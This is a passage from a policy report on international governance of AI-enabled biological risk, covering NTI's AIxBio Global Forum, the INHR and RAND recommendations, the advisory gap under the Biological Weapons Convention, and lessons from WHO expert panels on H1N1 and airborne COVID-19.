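WHO would find it hard to bring AI companies into its advisory groups, but some of these companies already take part in the AIxBio Global Forum. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological threats, runs this forum. INHR, a non-profit with offices in Geneva and the United States, and the research organisation RAND have also gathered experts on AI and biology. All three organisations can invite people and publish without member states' approval, but no government has to respond to what they publish.

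### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI proposed the forum in a 2023 report on AI and the life sciences. On 11 January 2024, NTI gathered specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning and security policy to plan it, explaining that no international body coordinated work on the subject. The forum held its first meeting online three months later. According to NTI, more than 25 people attended, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, representatives of multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India and Nigeria.

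According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, the Forum aims to develop a shared understanding of the risks, support tools and practices that reduce them, and promote national and global rules. It has more than 25 members, and NTI names the 19 who wanted to make their participation public. They include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Brian Tse of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. These members clearly give the Forum more AI expertise than WHO's dual-use group has, but Griffin is the only one of the 19 who works for a leading AI developer.

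NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) weighs speed against authority in a comparison of seven organisations, including the UN's civil aviation agency. The agency has 193 member countries and a lot of credibility, but it takes about two years to produce a standard, which NTI considered probably too slow for AI. Private bodies move faster but may have limited reach without official ties. NTI decided to start with an independent forum and left open whether it should later join a UN agency, stay independent, or become part of an existing AI initiative.

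The plan was for the Forum to become a separate organisation with its own staff within two to three years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2027. In August 2026, NTI was still convening the Forum's newest working group and handling applications to join it. The plan is plausible, because NTI has spun off an organisation before, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

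### From working groups to a public statement

The Forum set up two technical working groups, one on biological design tools and one on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. They met on 25 September and 17 October 2024. More than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations took part across the two meetings, according to Nikki Teran, a consultant who described them for NTI.

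The group on design tools discussed a project to record metadata about how someone has used a tool. A DNA company could check this when it receives an order, to help it judge the customer's intent. The group also wanted better screening of designs. Screeners usually look for similarity to the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, but an AI tool might design a protein that works like a known toxin without having a similar sequence. Screening would then have to consider the protein's structure or likely function, which the group acknowledged needs more work.

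The other group asked for better horizon scanning, standard ways of testing AI models, more third-party testing, and a clear general account of the risks. NTI has since worked on most of these, including a public statement in 2025, two horizon scans in 2026 and a new group on testing. The meetings evidently helped set NTI's agenda. But the first scan appeared 17 months after the October meeting, so a private forum isn't always quick.

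NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warned that AI could help less skilled people cause harm with biology, enable skilled people to cause more of it, and weaken defences such as the screening of DNA orders. The signatories thought that within a few years, without sufficient safeguards, someone might be able to design a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. More than 35 experts had signed at the launch, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, and the number later grew to 43. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, and David Relman, one of the six dissenters over Fouchier's bird flu paper.

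Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only signatory from a leading AI developer, and affiliations are listed for identification only. Griffin is not among the signatories. One absence is weak evidence, but it seems easier to get a company to attend a meeting than to get its staff to endorse a text.

It is nearly impossible to tell whether anyone acted on the statement, because the signatories asked governments, industry and others to "work together" on governance and technical safeguards, and almost any policy would count as that. NTI's own recommendations, issued alongside the statement, are easier to check. NTI wanted governments and private funders to fund safeguards on biological AI tools, and life science funders to consider biosecurity when they award grants. It also held an event about the statement at a 2025 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, announced in NTI's *A Call to Action*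 (2025), so diplomats at least had a chance to hear the argument. NTI's list of the Forum's activities contains meetings, papers and statements but no decision by a government or a company, though some influence may have been private.

### Two horizon scans in 2026

NTI plans to publish a scan every six months, with input from about 10 to 20 experts and a review by the Forum's working group, according to its *AIxBio Horizon Scans*. Teran writes the scans from interviews and published work, without the scoring rounds that WHO used. This makes disagreements easier to describe, but readers can't tell how many experts took each side.

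Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* drew on 21 experts consulted in late 2025. By then, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outperforming expert virologists on a written test in the experts' own specialities. The scan also reported that 16 of the 302 AI-designed phages had been viable. Teran expected AI agents to become much better at using biological software within 6 to 18 months, and automated laboratories to run more experiments without a person. Many current safeguards depend on a trained scientist noticing that something looks wrong, so an unstaffed laboratory would need safeguards built into the system.

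The experts disagreed about whether models that write genomes were revolutionary or disappointing, and whether biology needs more data or just better algorithms. Some expected the leading companies to keep up their voluntary safeguards, while others were much more pessimistic. WHO's published rankings don't show disagreements of this kind.

The next scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), covered interviews up to the beginning of April 2026 and found steady progress but no transformation. In one collaboration, GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory. Yet experts said such laboratories could automate particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher performs. Several experts also complained that the field had produced many tests of AI models without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

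Teran added two models released after the interviews, Claude Mythos Preview on 8 April and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The scan describes the Trump–Xi summit of 14–15 May as upcoming, so it was written within about five weeks of both releases. WHO's dual-use group took longer than that to report on any of its meetings. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and NTI's next scan was not due until around November.

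The scans seem to have recorded policy more than they changed it. Teran considered the most significant policy development to be a US Senate bill that would make DNA companies screen their orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced that bill on 4 February 2026, a month before NTI published its first scan. The AI companies had also begun restricting their models before then.

### Comparing tests across borders

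The complaint about tests without thresholds seems to have had some effect inside NTI. NTI says that in 2026 it and Concordia AI launched a working group of people in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. SecureBio, an American non-profit that does such tests, gives the group technical advice.

The first problem in NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is that two testers can get different results from the same model. One may have set the model to reason at "high" effort and the other at "max", without either reporting it. The group's organisers plan a standard reporting template that would make such differences visible. They also plan an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards and release, to see whether they disagree about the evidence, the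 likely attackers or the amount of risk they would accept.

NTI distinguishes between three types of test that people often confuse. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions about failed experiments correctly (a measure of capability), refuses 95% of dangerous requests (a measure of safeguards), and raises novices' success rate in a laboratory by ten percentage points (a measure of uplift). None of these figures measures the risk of an attack, which also depends on who the attackers are, what materials they can get and which step was stopping them. A shared vocabulary for these distinctions would be very useful to WHO, whose advisers would otherwise have to work them out themselves.

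The group won't test or certify any model, and its members may discuss only public information. They can't share exact prompts, unpublished results or ways around a model's safeguards. So a Chinese tester who found a serious weakness in an American model could report it there only if it was already public, and then only in general terms.

These rules probably reflect legal concerns as well as caution. Teran reported growing concern that export controls, already an obstacle in the bird flu dispute, might cover tests of AI models. NTI has a separate project on the legal barriers to sharing such information. Hayley Severance, who helps run NTI's biological programme, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* that the aim was for people to "know the boundaries in which they can have those discussions".

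Participation is by invitation, and NTI does not publish the membership list, so outsiders can't check who takes part. The group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. This makes frank discussion easier, particularly for Chinese and American testers, whose governments often treat each other as rivals. WHO, by contrast, names its advisers and sometimes invites public comment on them, which gives it more legitimacy.

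### INHR's recommendations and RAND's workshop

INHR and the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, run a dialogue between experts from the United States, China and other countries, mainly about military AI. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology, whose members met over the following 19 months in places including Thailand, Geneva and Shanghai. In December 2025 INHR published the resulting 20 recommendations in *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025).

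Fourteen organisations endorsed them, counting INHR itself. They include Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University in Russia, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States. No leading AI developer is among them. The recommendations are a good deal more specific than NTI's statement:

- Governments should test powerful general and biological AI models for dangerous capabilities, or oversee such testing. Testers should use safe substitutes where a realistic experiment might create something dangerous.
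- Tests should cover AI models together with the robots and software they use, because a combination may be able to do things that no single part can.
- Each country should name an agency as its technical contact on AIxBio risks.
- Companies that make DNA should screen orders and check who their customers are, and similar policies should cover the makers of benchtop DNA printers.
- Governments should consider whether to limit downloads of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

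A ministry official could turn some of these into a work plan. But the advice on downloads, which is the most contentious, is only that governments "consider" the matter, perhaps because the endorsers could not agree on more. INHR notes that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of everyone in the dialogue. The text takes its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from WHO's 2022 framework, a small example of WHO's work being useful to others.

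RAND's workshop took place alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. RAND and NTI sent about 25 experts a questionnaire, then held three sessions with them on risk thresholds, research priorities and collaboration. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a measurable trigger to a response agreed in advance. For example, if a model raised novices' success in harmless laboratory tasks by more than a set amount, its developer would have to restrict access to it. A year later, the experts in NTI's spring 2026 scan were still asking for agreed thresholds.

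The RAND participants also proposed eight actions, including finding focal points for collaboration through bodies such as WHO. So although their workshop was private, they saw a need for official bodies.

### Do the same people and funders keep appearing?

Three private bodies, NTI, RAND and INHR, call for similar safeguards, but they did not reach their views entirely independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. NTI co-organised RAND's workshop, and a RAND researcher sits on NTI's Forum. Of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations, five have someone on NTI's public member list, and someone from a sixth signed NTI's statement.

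| INHR endorser | On NTI's public member list | Signed NTI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Brian Tse | Yes |
| IBBIS | Piers Millett | Yes |
| Sentinel Bio | Claire Qureshi | Yes |
| Tianjin University biosafety centre | Weiwen Zhang | Yes |
| United Services Institution of India | Ravi Panwar | No |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Nobody | Tom Inglesby |

WHO's dual-use group also has members from Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins centre. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people know both AI and biosecurity well, and it can help groups avoid repeating each other's work. The other eight INHR endorsers aren't on NTI's public member list, and they include the Russian university and two of the four Chinese or partly Chinese organisations. INHR's text therefore carries some independent weight, but less than it would if none of its endorsers had members in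 the other groups.

The Forum's funding is harder to trace, because NTI names no funders on the Forum's page. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, says it recommended $7,831,500 over three years for NTI's work on catastrophic biological risks. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2023) dates the award to April 2023, before the Forum existed. When Open Philanthropy made an earlier grant of about $6 million, it thought NTI was unlikely to get substantial general support for its biosecurity programme from anyone else. Open Philanthropy says it has also supported SecureBio and Brown University's Pandemic Center, where another signatory of NTI's statement works.

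NTI's biological work has probably depended heavily on one funder, but that doesn't establish who pays for the Forum. NTI as a whole has other donors, including Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation that gave it $1.3 million in 2023 under its peace and security programme. INHR credits a different donor, Founders Pledge, with making its recommendations possible. NTI could show who funds the Forum by publishing its budget and donors, and its own 2024 plan called for financial transparency.

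AI companies have also begun to contribute. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 projects to share $1 million and up to another $1 million in credits for using its models, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grants included one for NTI's project on information-sharing and one for a project by the Council on Strategic Risks, an INHR endorser. Scientific American reported that NTI's share was unclear. An even split would give NTI about $71,000 in cash, less than 3% of what the Open Philanthropy grant provided each year.

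That is too little to make NTI dependent on OpenAI, but it still creates a conflict of interest because NTI also convenes the people who are working out how to interpret tests of OpenAI's models. The new group refuses to certify models, which limits the damage because OpenAI can't buy a favourable verdict from it. But a company might still prefer a reporting template that leaves out embarrassing details, so the group should publish the reasons for its choices.

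### The gap at the Biological Weapons Convention

A private forum can advise governments but can't represent them. Governments do meet under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. But the convention has no standing scientific body to explain how a technology such as AI affects the ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a body, which can set up temporary groups of specialists on particular subjects.

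In 2022 the convention's members agreed to work towards a scientific advisory mechanism. One proposal was a "hybrid" with two stages. Experts from any member state could join an open body to gather and discuss information, which would help with legitimacy by giving every country a say. A smaller group would then examine the subject in more depth than the open body could.

The InterAcademy Partnership tested this design with the US National Academies, using AI as the test topic. It held an open-format virtual meeting on 14 November 2023 to narrow the questions. On 27 and 28 February 2024, 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, according to the Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. They came from all five UN regional groups, and the officers included people from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Iran and Argentina. Both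 meetings were by invitation.

In Trieste, participants heard three briefings, then split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm security and international cooperation. They singled out AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the convention because someone could use it to design toxins. They also suggested a primer on AI for governments, a regular agenda item on AI, and a temporary working group to study protein design and similar developments.

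The meeting's report, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), mostly lists possibilities. Among them are that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by helping them share information, and that it could widen the gap because the tools require money and expertise. The report explains the apparent contradiction by noting that the discussion of benefits had left out the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools. A standing body could have revisited that question, but the meeting lasted only two days.

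The organisers concluded that the trial had worked, both for assembling such a body and for simulating its discussions. They were judging their own event, but it did show that scientists from very different countries could discuss AI and weapons and accept a common record. The two-stage design worked less well, because the small groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the virtual meeting, so the open stage had not narrowed the subject much. A more specific assignment, such as what governments should ask companies to test before releasing a protein design tool, would have given the smaller group more to do.

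The trial also left out the hardest parts. The academies had invited the participants, so no government had to accept an expert it distrusted. Nor did any government have to accept advice that might restrict its industry, because the participants did not try to write recommendations. Decisions at the real convention need consensus, so one government can block a text that everyone else supports.

Some of the technical findings soon went out of date. In February 2024 the participants listed as a limitation that protein design tools could not yet handle anything as complex as a virus. Nineteen months later, the Stanford and Arc Institute team announced its working phages. A standing body could have updated the assessment, which a one-off meeting cannot do.

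The convention's members were still discussing how to strengthen it in 2025. That December, INHR was still asking governments to consider creating a process for expert scientific support, and Chinese, Russian and American organisations endorsed the request. The endorsements don't bind their governments, but they make it harder for a delegation to object to a scientific body that some of its own country's experts want.

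## What makes a panel's advice trustworthy, and how has it failed?

A scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention would have to convince governments that distrust one another. Having expert members wouldn't be enough, because those governments would also want to know who chose the experts, who pays them and what happens when they disagree. WHO has dealt with these questions for decades. Its staff have views on what works, which can be checked against a record that includes some serious failures.

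### What the conveners think

Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed 41 WHO headquarters staff between March and June 2016. Six of the interviews were pilots, and the results come from the other 35. The study has five main findings:

1. WHO convenes committees mainly for technical advice, but also for strategic reasons, such as building consensus or drawing attention to an issue.
2. An independent committee needs autonomy from WHO, from its members' employers and governments, and from whoever receives the advice.
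3. Quality, relevance and legitimacy are closely linked, so a choice that improves one of them may weaken another.
4. Staff have to protect a committee from outside influence while helping it understand the political setting.
5. A committee benefits from contact with the people who can act on its advice, but too much contact can compromise the science.

Interviewees were most candid about WHO's strategic reasons for convening experts. One said that WHO may convene a committee "to ensure political cover for the organization" when it doesn't much need the technical input. Another explained that WHO can print a caveat that the opinions are the experts' and not its own. The experts can then speak freely, and WHO has an answer for member states that dislike the advice.

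This isn't always cynical, since a committee can be a good place to try out an idea that governments aren't ready for. But outsiders often can't tell which purpose a committee serves. For example, a WHO commission on chronic diseases left taxes on sugary drinks out of its recommendations, although two earlier WHO groups had supported them. The commission's job was to agree on political messages rather than assess the evidence, but it described its proposals as evidence-based. A reader could easily have concluded that the case for the taxes was weak, and the Director-General had to say publicly that WHO still supported them.

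The interviews are good evidence of what conveners find difficult but weaker evidence of what makes a health ministry trust advice, because Gopinathan and colleagues did not interview committee members or the governments that use the advice. The researchers also cite Dunn and Laing, who argued that quality, relevance and legitimacy poorly reflect what policymakers care about. All three researchers behind the interviews had worked for WHO or served on its advisory bodies, which probably helped them get frank answers but may have made them more sympathetic to the staff's problems.

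### Four trade-offs

Staff in a hurry tend to invite experts they already know. These experts may be excellent, but one interviewee had seen departments rely on "a club of people" who all shared a single view. An open call for nominations reaches more people and is easier to defend, but takes time that a department may not have when governments want an answer.

Expertise is also unevenly spread across countries. One interviewee, in whose field most specialists were in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, accepted that WHO couldn't invite only people from those countries. Another said that WHO would not compromise on competence for geographic balance. But where experts come from can affect their competence, since some from rich countries have no idea what it is like to work under the conditions their guidelines are meant for. Gopinathan and colleagues suggest reserving two or three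 seats for less experienced candidates when WHO can't find the expertise it needs in poorer countries.

Openness makes advice more legitimate, but people may not suggest an unusual idea if they expect the press to report it. One department excluded observers from its deliberations because funders and other organisations had used their observer seats to influence the debate. A reasonable compromise is to hold the discussion in private and publish the evidence, the reasoning and any dissent afterwards.

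Strict rules on conflicts of interest can leave a committee short of people who know the subject. One interviewee worried about excluding a scientist because a drug company had given money to the scientist's university, and feared ending up with people "completely out of the business". Another thought this was an excuse and that WHO could find unconflicted experts if it looked harder. Both could be right about their own fields. A panel on chatbots and biology would probably have trouble finding unconflicted experts, because many of the people who know how to test AI models work for the developers or take contracts from them.

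WHO's rules also focused on financial interests. Several interviewees said WHO paid too little attention to other interests, such as an expert's loyalty to an employer that runs projects in the field. Donors pose a similar problem because a donor that funds a guideline may also be funding a trial of the treatment the guideline covers.

### Recommendations without reviews

In 2003 WHO approved guideline-writing rules that called for systematic reviews of the evidence. For *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (2007), Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim interviewed department directors or their delegates between September 2003 and February 2004 about what their departments did in practice. They analysed answers from 16 departments, which together issued close to 180 reports with recommendations a year.

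Almost every department convened experts, but only a few used systematic reviews and only one director reported grading the quality of the evidence. Some departments left the use of evidence to the experts. One director said that consensus usually meant "the lowest common denominator" or the views of a strong person at the table. Another said, "No harms are likely, since the recommendations were made by the top experts."

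Oxman and colleagues also read four clinical guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness. They expected to find the best practice there because these fields have plenty of clinical research. Three of the four guidelines had no section on methods, and none linked its recommendations explicitly to evidence.

The timing was a little unfair to WHO, because the rules were only months old and some departments had started their guidelines before the rules existed. But none of the directors had used the rules, only two planned to, and WHO had not set up any way to enforce them.

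WHO responded in 2007 by creating a Guidelines Review Committee of staff and outside advisers. The committee examines each guideline at the planning stage and again before publication, and can block one that falls short. WHO also committed to systematic reviews and adopted GRADE, a method for rating confidence in the evidence, from high to very low, and the strength of recommendations.

Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, tested whether this made a difference by matching each of ten guidelines that the committee had approved with an older one from the same department on a similar topic. Assessors scored all 20 with a standard checklist. The average score for rigour rose from 31% to 68%, and the score for editorial independence, which covers the handling of conflicts of interest, rose from 21% to 74%.

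Three of the ten pairs showed little improvement or got worse. The assessors also knew when WHO had published each guideline, which could have biased them, and other changes at WHO might explain some of the gain. But Sinclair and colleagues also scored three recent documents that had not gone through the committee, and they scored about the same as the old guidelines. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that the committee contributed to the gain and that WHO's methods hadn't simply improved with time.

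Some departments avoided the committee by calling a guideline a "policy brief" or a "meeting report". One director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy". The checklist also measures mainly how a department produced and reported its advice, so a guideline with a high score could still be wrong.

The reforms did less to change how confidently panels wrote. According to *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014), WHO made 289 strong recommendations between 2007 and 2012 in guidelines that used GRADE fully, and 160 of them (about 55%) were based on evidence that deserved low or very low confidence. Such recommendations can be justified, for instance when a disease is deadly and the treatment is fairly safe, but GRADE treats them as exceptions.

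*Going into the black box* (Ingold, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes how WHO produced a 2019 update of its HIV testing guidelines. Ingold, who worked at WHO, observed 16 meetings, and the team interviewed 13 people involved. The systematic reviews focused on whether each approach to testing worked, preferably in randomised trials. The panel also had to consider cost, fairness, feasibility and what patients wanted, but the reviews contained little on these, so members filled the gaps with their own judgement. Interviewees added that countries and donors may ignore a recommendation that isn't strong, which gives panels a reason to overstate their confidence.

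One of Ingold's interviewees thought that the criticism of 2007 had made WHO so nervous about expert opinion that it had "gone totally in the other direction" and now defined evidence too narrowly. AIxBio panels could make the same mistake. A panel on chatbots might find one or two good trials of novices in a laboratory and nothing comparable on how attackers behave. Considering only the trials would leave out much of what matters, but a panel that filled the gap with judgement would need to tell readers where the evidence stopped.

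### The secret flu advisers

On 11 June 2009 Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, declared that a new H1N1 flu had become a pandemic. She had consulted an emergency committee of 16 people whose names WHO kept private. The disease turned out to be mild for most patients. By the following year, governments were cancelling vaccine contracts and had billions of dollars' worth of unused flu drugs.

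Cohen and Carter's *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (2010) reports an investigation of WHO's advisers by the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Its strongest evidence concerned guidance from 2004, in which WHO suggested that countries planning to use antiviral drugs in a pandemic would need to stockpile them. Fred Hayden, a flu expert, wrote that part while Roche, which made the leading drug, was paying him for lectures and consultancy. Hayden said that experts had filled in declarations of interest for the 2002 meeting behind the guidance, and they had often disclosed their industry ties elsewhere. But WHO did not publish the declarations with the guidance, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, refused the journalists' request for them, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*.

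The complaint about the emergency committee was that outsiders couldn't check for conflicts at all. Chan replied that WHO had withheld the names to protect members from commercial and other pressure, and would release them when the committee finished its work. She denied that commercial interests had entered her decisions "for one second", but agreed that WHO needed stricter rules on dealing with industry. Two days later WHO went further and expressed regret that it had not listed the advisers' industry ties in the 2004 guidance, as CIDRAP's *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010) reported.

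CIDRAP's *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions* (2010) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Canada had ordered large amounts of vaccine well before the declaration. This counts against one of the BMJ's suspicions, that committee members with industry ties might have pushed for a declaration because it would trigger vaccine orders. The article also reports that Cohen and Carter, the journalists who raised the suspicion, conceded the point when *Nature* challenged them.

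WHO released the names of its H1N1 committee's members in August 2010, after the pandemic had ended and 14 months after declaring it. *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010) reported that five of the 16 members had current or past ties to the drug industry. The information came too late for anyone to use it to question the committee's advice while that advice still mattered.

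An outside committee that reviewed WHO's handling of the pandemic reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. It also told WHO to appoint experts more openly and to disclose the identity, background and relevant relationships of emergency committee members when it proposed to appoint them.

The review's own independence was open to question. According to IP-Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict on Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010), critics had complained that 13 of the 29 reviewers were already part of the International Health Regulations system that had managed the response. This doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, and the dates of the vaccine orders support them. But WHO had made its own defence harder by not publishing its advisers' names and interests in 2009. If it had, critics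 could have examined the five real cases instead of speculating about all sixteen advisers.

Chan's worry about pressure on the experts was reasonable, but WHO already named its vaccine advisers, who attract plenty of commercial interest. WHO has since changed its practice and published the members' names when it convened an emergency committee on COVID-19 in January 2020.

Other recommendations from the 2011 review had less effect. The review was of high quality but fell short on relevance. One of Gopinathan's interviewees called the report technically excellent but said that little had come of it because the reviewers had not discussed their proposals with policymakers.

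### Airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." WHO held that the virus spread mainly through droplets, which an infected person coughs out and which fall to the ground within a metre or two. Other scientists thought that much smaller particles, called aerosols, could stay in the air and infect people across a room. The disagreement mattered because distance and clean hands help against droplets, but aerosols call for ventilation and better masks.

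In early April 2020, Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, and 35 other scientists asked WHO to take airborne spread of COVID-19 more seriously. WHO quickly arranged a meeting with its infection-control advisers, but its advice stayed the same. Some participants later told *The New York Times* that a few strong advocates of handwashing had dominated the discussion. In July, Morawska and Donald Milton, an American specialist in airborne disease, published an appeal supported by 239 scientists. WHO then acknowledged that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It described infection by inhaled aerosols more clearly in April 2021, but did not plainly use the word "airborne" on its public information page until that December.

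WHO's guidance group consisted mostly of infection control specialists, many with hospital backgrounds, and had little expertise in aerosol physics. This probably mattered. Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman found in a 2006 review of research on panels that specialists tend to recommend the techniques of their own speciality. Mary-Louise McLaws, an epidemiologist in the guidance group, told *The New York Times* that looking again at airflow was a very good idea but would send a shudder through the infection control world. She evidently thought her colleagues had professional habits to protect, which a declaration of financial interests would not have revealed.

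WHO also had reasons for its position. Benedetta Allegranzi, who led its work on infection control, said in July 2020 that WHO considered airborne spread possible but that the evidence for it was not solid or clear. Hospitals used "airborne" as a technical term for diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, and classifying a disease that way meant using special rooms and tight-fitting respirators. The respirators were scarce in 2020, and many countries could not have supplied them to every health worker. From early in the pandemic, WHO did recommend airborne precautions for procedures known to produce aerosols, such as putting a patient on a ventilator. In 2024 it published agreed terms for germs that spread through the air, after a long consultation to get different disciplines to use the same words.

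These points explain caution about respirators better than they explain the delay over ventilation. WHO could have recommended opening windows more forcefully while experts argued about particle sizes, because doing so is cheap. The points also don't justify WHO's message in March 2020 that the virus was "NOT" airborne, when the evidence might at most have supported "we don't yet know". Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, said in 2022 that she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier.

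The group's make-up probably slowed WHO down, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the US CDC had different advisers and was also slow, acknowledging airborne spread only in October 2020. People throughout infection control commonly assumed that most respiratory viruses travel in large droplets, so other experts in the field would probably have given much the same advice. WHO needed people from another discipline, and it later set up a separate panel on ventilation and engineering.

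The reforms of 2007 may also have contributed. After years of criticism for relying on opinion, WHO had taught its staff to prefer randomised trials, but nobody could run a trial that deliberately exposed people to a new and deadly virus across a room. The evidence for airborne spread came from physics, outbreaks in restaurants and choirs, and animal studies. This is only a guess about what guided the group, but Ingold and colleagues describe the same preference for trials in 2019, just before the pandemic.

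### Locating the failures

*There Is No One Truth* (Braun, Sell and colleagues, 2026) examines six committees that advised Germany's national and state governments on COVID-19. It uses an OECD framework that divides scientific advice into four stages: framing the question, choosing the advisers, producing the advice and communicating it. WHO's three failures look quite different under this framework.

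| Stage | Guidelines before 2007 | Flu advice | Airborne COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Little attention to harms or local conditions | No clear failure | Probably too centred on hospital precautions |
| Choosing the advisers | Few experts in research methods, few people affected | Advisers with industry ties | Few aerosol specialists |
| Producing the advice | Few systematic reviews | No commercial influence found | Too high a standard of proof for cheap precautions |
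| Communicating it | Methods often missing from the report | Names and interests withheld | False certainty, then slow correction |

Before 2007, WHO's main problem was how it produced its advice, and it fixed part of this by setting up a committee that checks methods. With the flu, the worst failure was in communication, and publishing the panel members' names would have fixed most of it. For COVID-19, WHO needed a different mix of advisers and more honesty about uncertainty. Stricter financial disclosure would not have helped resolve the dispute over airborne transmission, and demanding more trials might have made it worse.

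The German committees show how hard it is to separate producing advice from communicating it. In Schleswig-Holstein the state's prime minister led the meetings, so the experts did both at the same time. This helped them answer the questions politicians had and let politicians weigh the options with them. But one member of another committee thought that experts might soften their views to be liked when politicians were in the room.

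As an unusual safeguard, Thuringia's committee wrote papers that recorded how far scientists disagreed on a subject. If the scientists were unanimous, the government needed a stronger justification for departing from their view. Politicians could still overrule the experts, but they couldn't easily pretend that the experts disagreed.

One of the German experts also described the problem of political cover, saying that politicians presented unpopular measures as the experts' advice and popular ones as their own decisions. Another called the national committee a "show commission". Most were more positive, but Braun and colleagues used interviews with only 11 members, five of them from Thuringia, and many of their observations come from one or two people.

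Braun and colleagues also describe the committees as dominated by academics, especially from biomedicine. But by their own count, biomedical experts were a majority on only two of the six, the national committee (68%) and Rhineland-Palatinate's (71%), and made up just 8% of North Rhine-Westphalia's. The lack of seats for ordinary people living under the restrictions may have been a bigger gap. The study examined only how the committees produced and communicated advice, but the members interviewed did not know why governments had chosen them.

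### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Mixed membership is among the best-supported features of a trustworthy panel. The 2006 review by Fretheim and colleagues drew on several studies in which panels with different memberships made different recommendations on medical procedures. Mixed groups often performed better than uniform ones, although conflict between members could cancel the benefit. Research on groups, mostly from psychology, also suggests that a group's judgement quickly becomes less reliable below about six members, and that each extra member above about 12 adds little.

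This evidence is clearer that membership matters than about whom to appoint. Fretheim and colleagues found no studies of how a panel's composition affects its advice on public health, which is closer to biorisk than a choice between two heart operations. In response to specialists' bias, Britain's agency for clinical guidelines let subject experts join a panel's discussions but did not necessarily give them a vote or a hand in the final wording. A panel on chatbots could try this with scientists from AI companies, who know the models well but have an interest in the result.

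Good evidence also supports using systematic reviews. In one study that Fretheim and colleagues cite, experts writing in textbooks and leading journals often gave advice on treating heart attacks that conflicted with the combined results of trials. In another, reviewers with more expertise in a subject had stronger opinions beforehand, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods. A panel should therefore have someone other than its leading specialists collect the studies. As Kieny and Moorthy point out, the panel's members still need to check which studies the reviewers included, because junior researchers often choose them and the choice can decide the result.

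The comparison by Sinclair and colleagues provides moderate support for an independent check on methods, such as WHO's Guidelines Review Committee. Such a check makes advice more rigorous on paper, and probably in fact, but the study did not measure whether patients did better.

The other common safeguards rest mostly on logic and experience:

- open calls for members, and wide consultation on drafts
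- published declarations of interests
- unpaid service in a personal capacity
- a chair without strong views on the subject
- a rule, agreed in advance, for what to do if members can't reach consensus
- a public record of dissent, which the origins group provided only in part
- seats for the people whom the advice will affect

Kieny and Moorthy add that a panel should include people willing to challenge accepted views, and that a chair shouldn't take silence for agreement. They don't test either idea, though the April 2020 meeting on aerosols makes both look sensible.

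These practices are worth keeping even though the evidence for them is weak. Publishing declarations takes little effort, and the flu dispute shows what can happen when they aren't published. Some of the practices also matter for fairness, whether or not they improve the advice. But a convener with limited time should probably put the mix of disciplines and the review of evidence first, and should not assume that a panel has reached the right answer because its paperwork is in order.

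WHO could also test more of the choices that go into setting up a panel. One of Ingold's interviewees thought two panels could look at the same evidence and make different recommendations. WHO could give the same studies on chatbots and laboratory work to two small panels, one of biologists and one that also included people who test AI models, and compare their advice. It could also compare open meetings with closed ones, or panels with and without a company scientist in the room. These experiments would need only a few dozen volunteers and some staff time.

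## What can direct research find out that a panel cannot?

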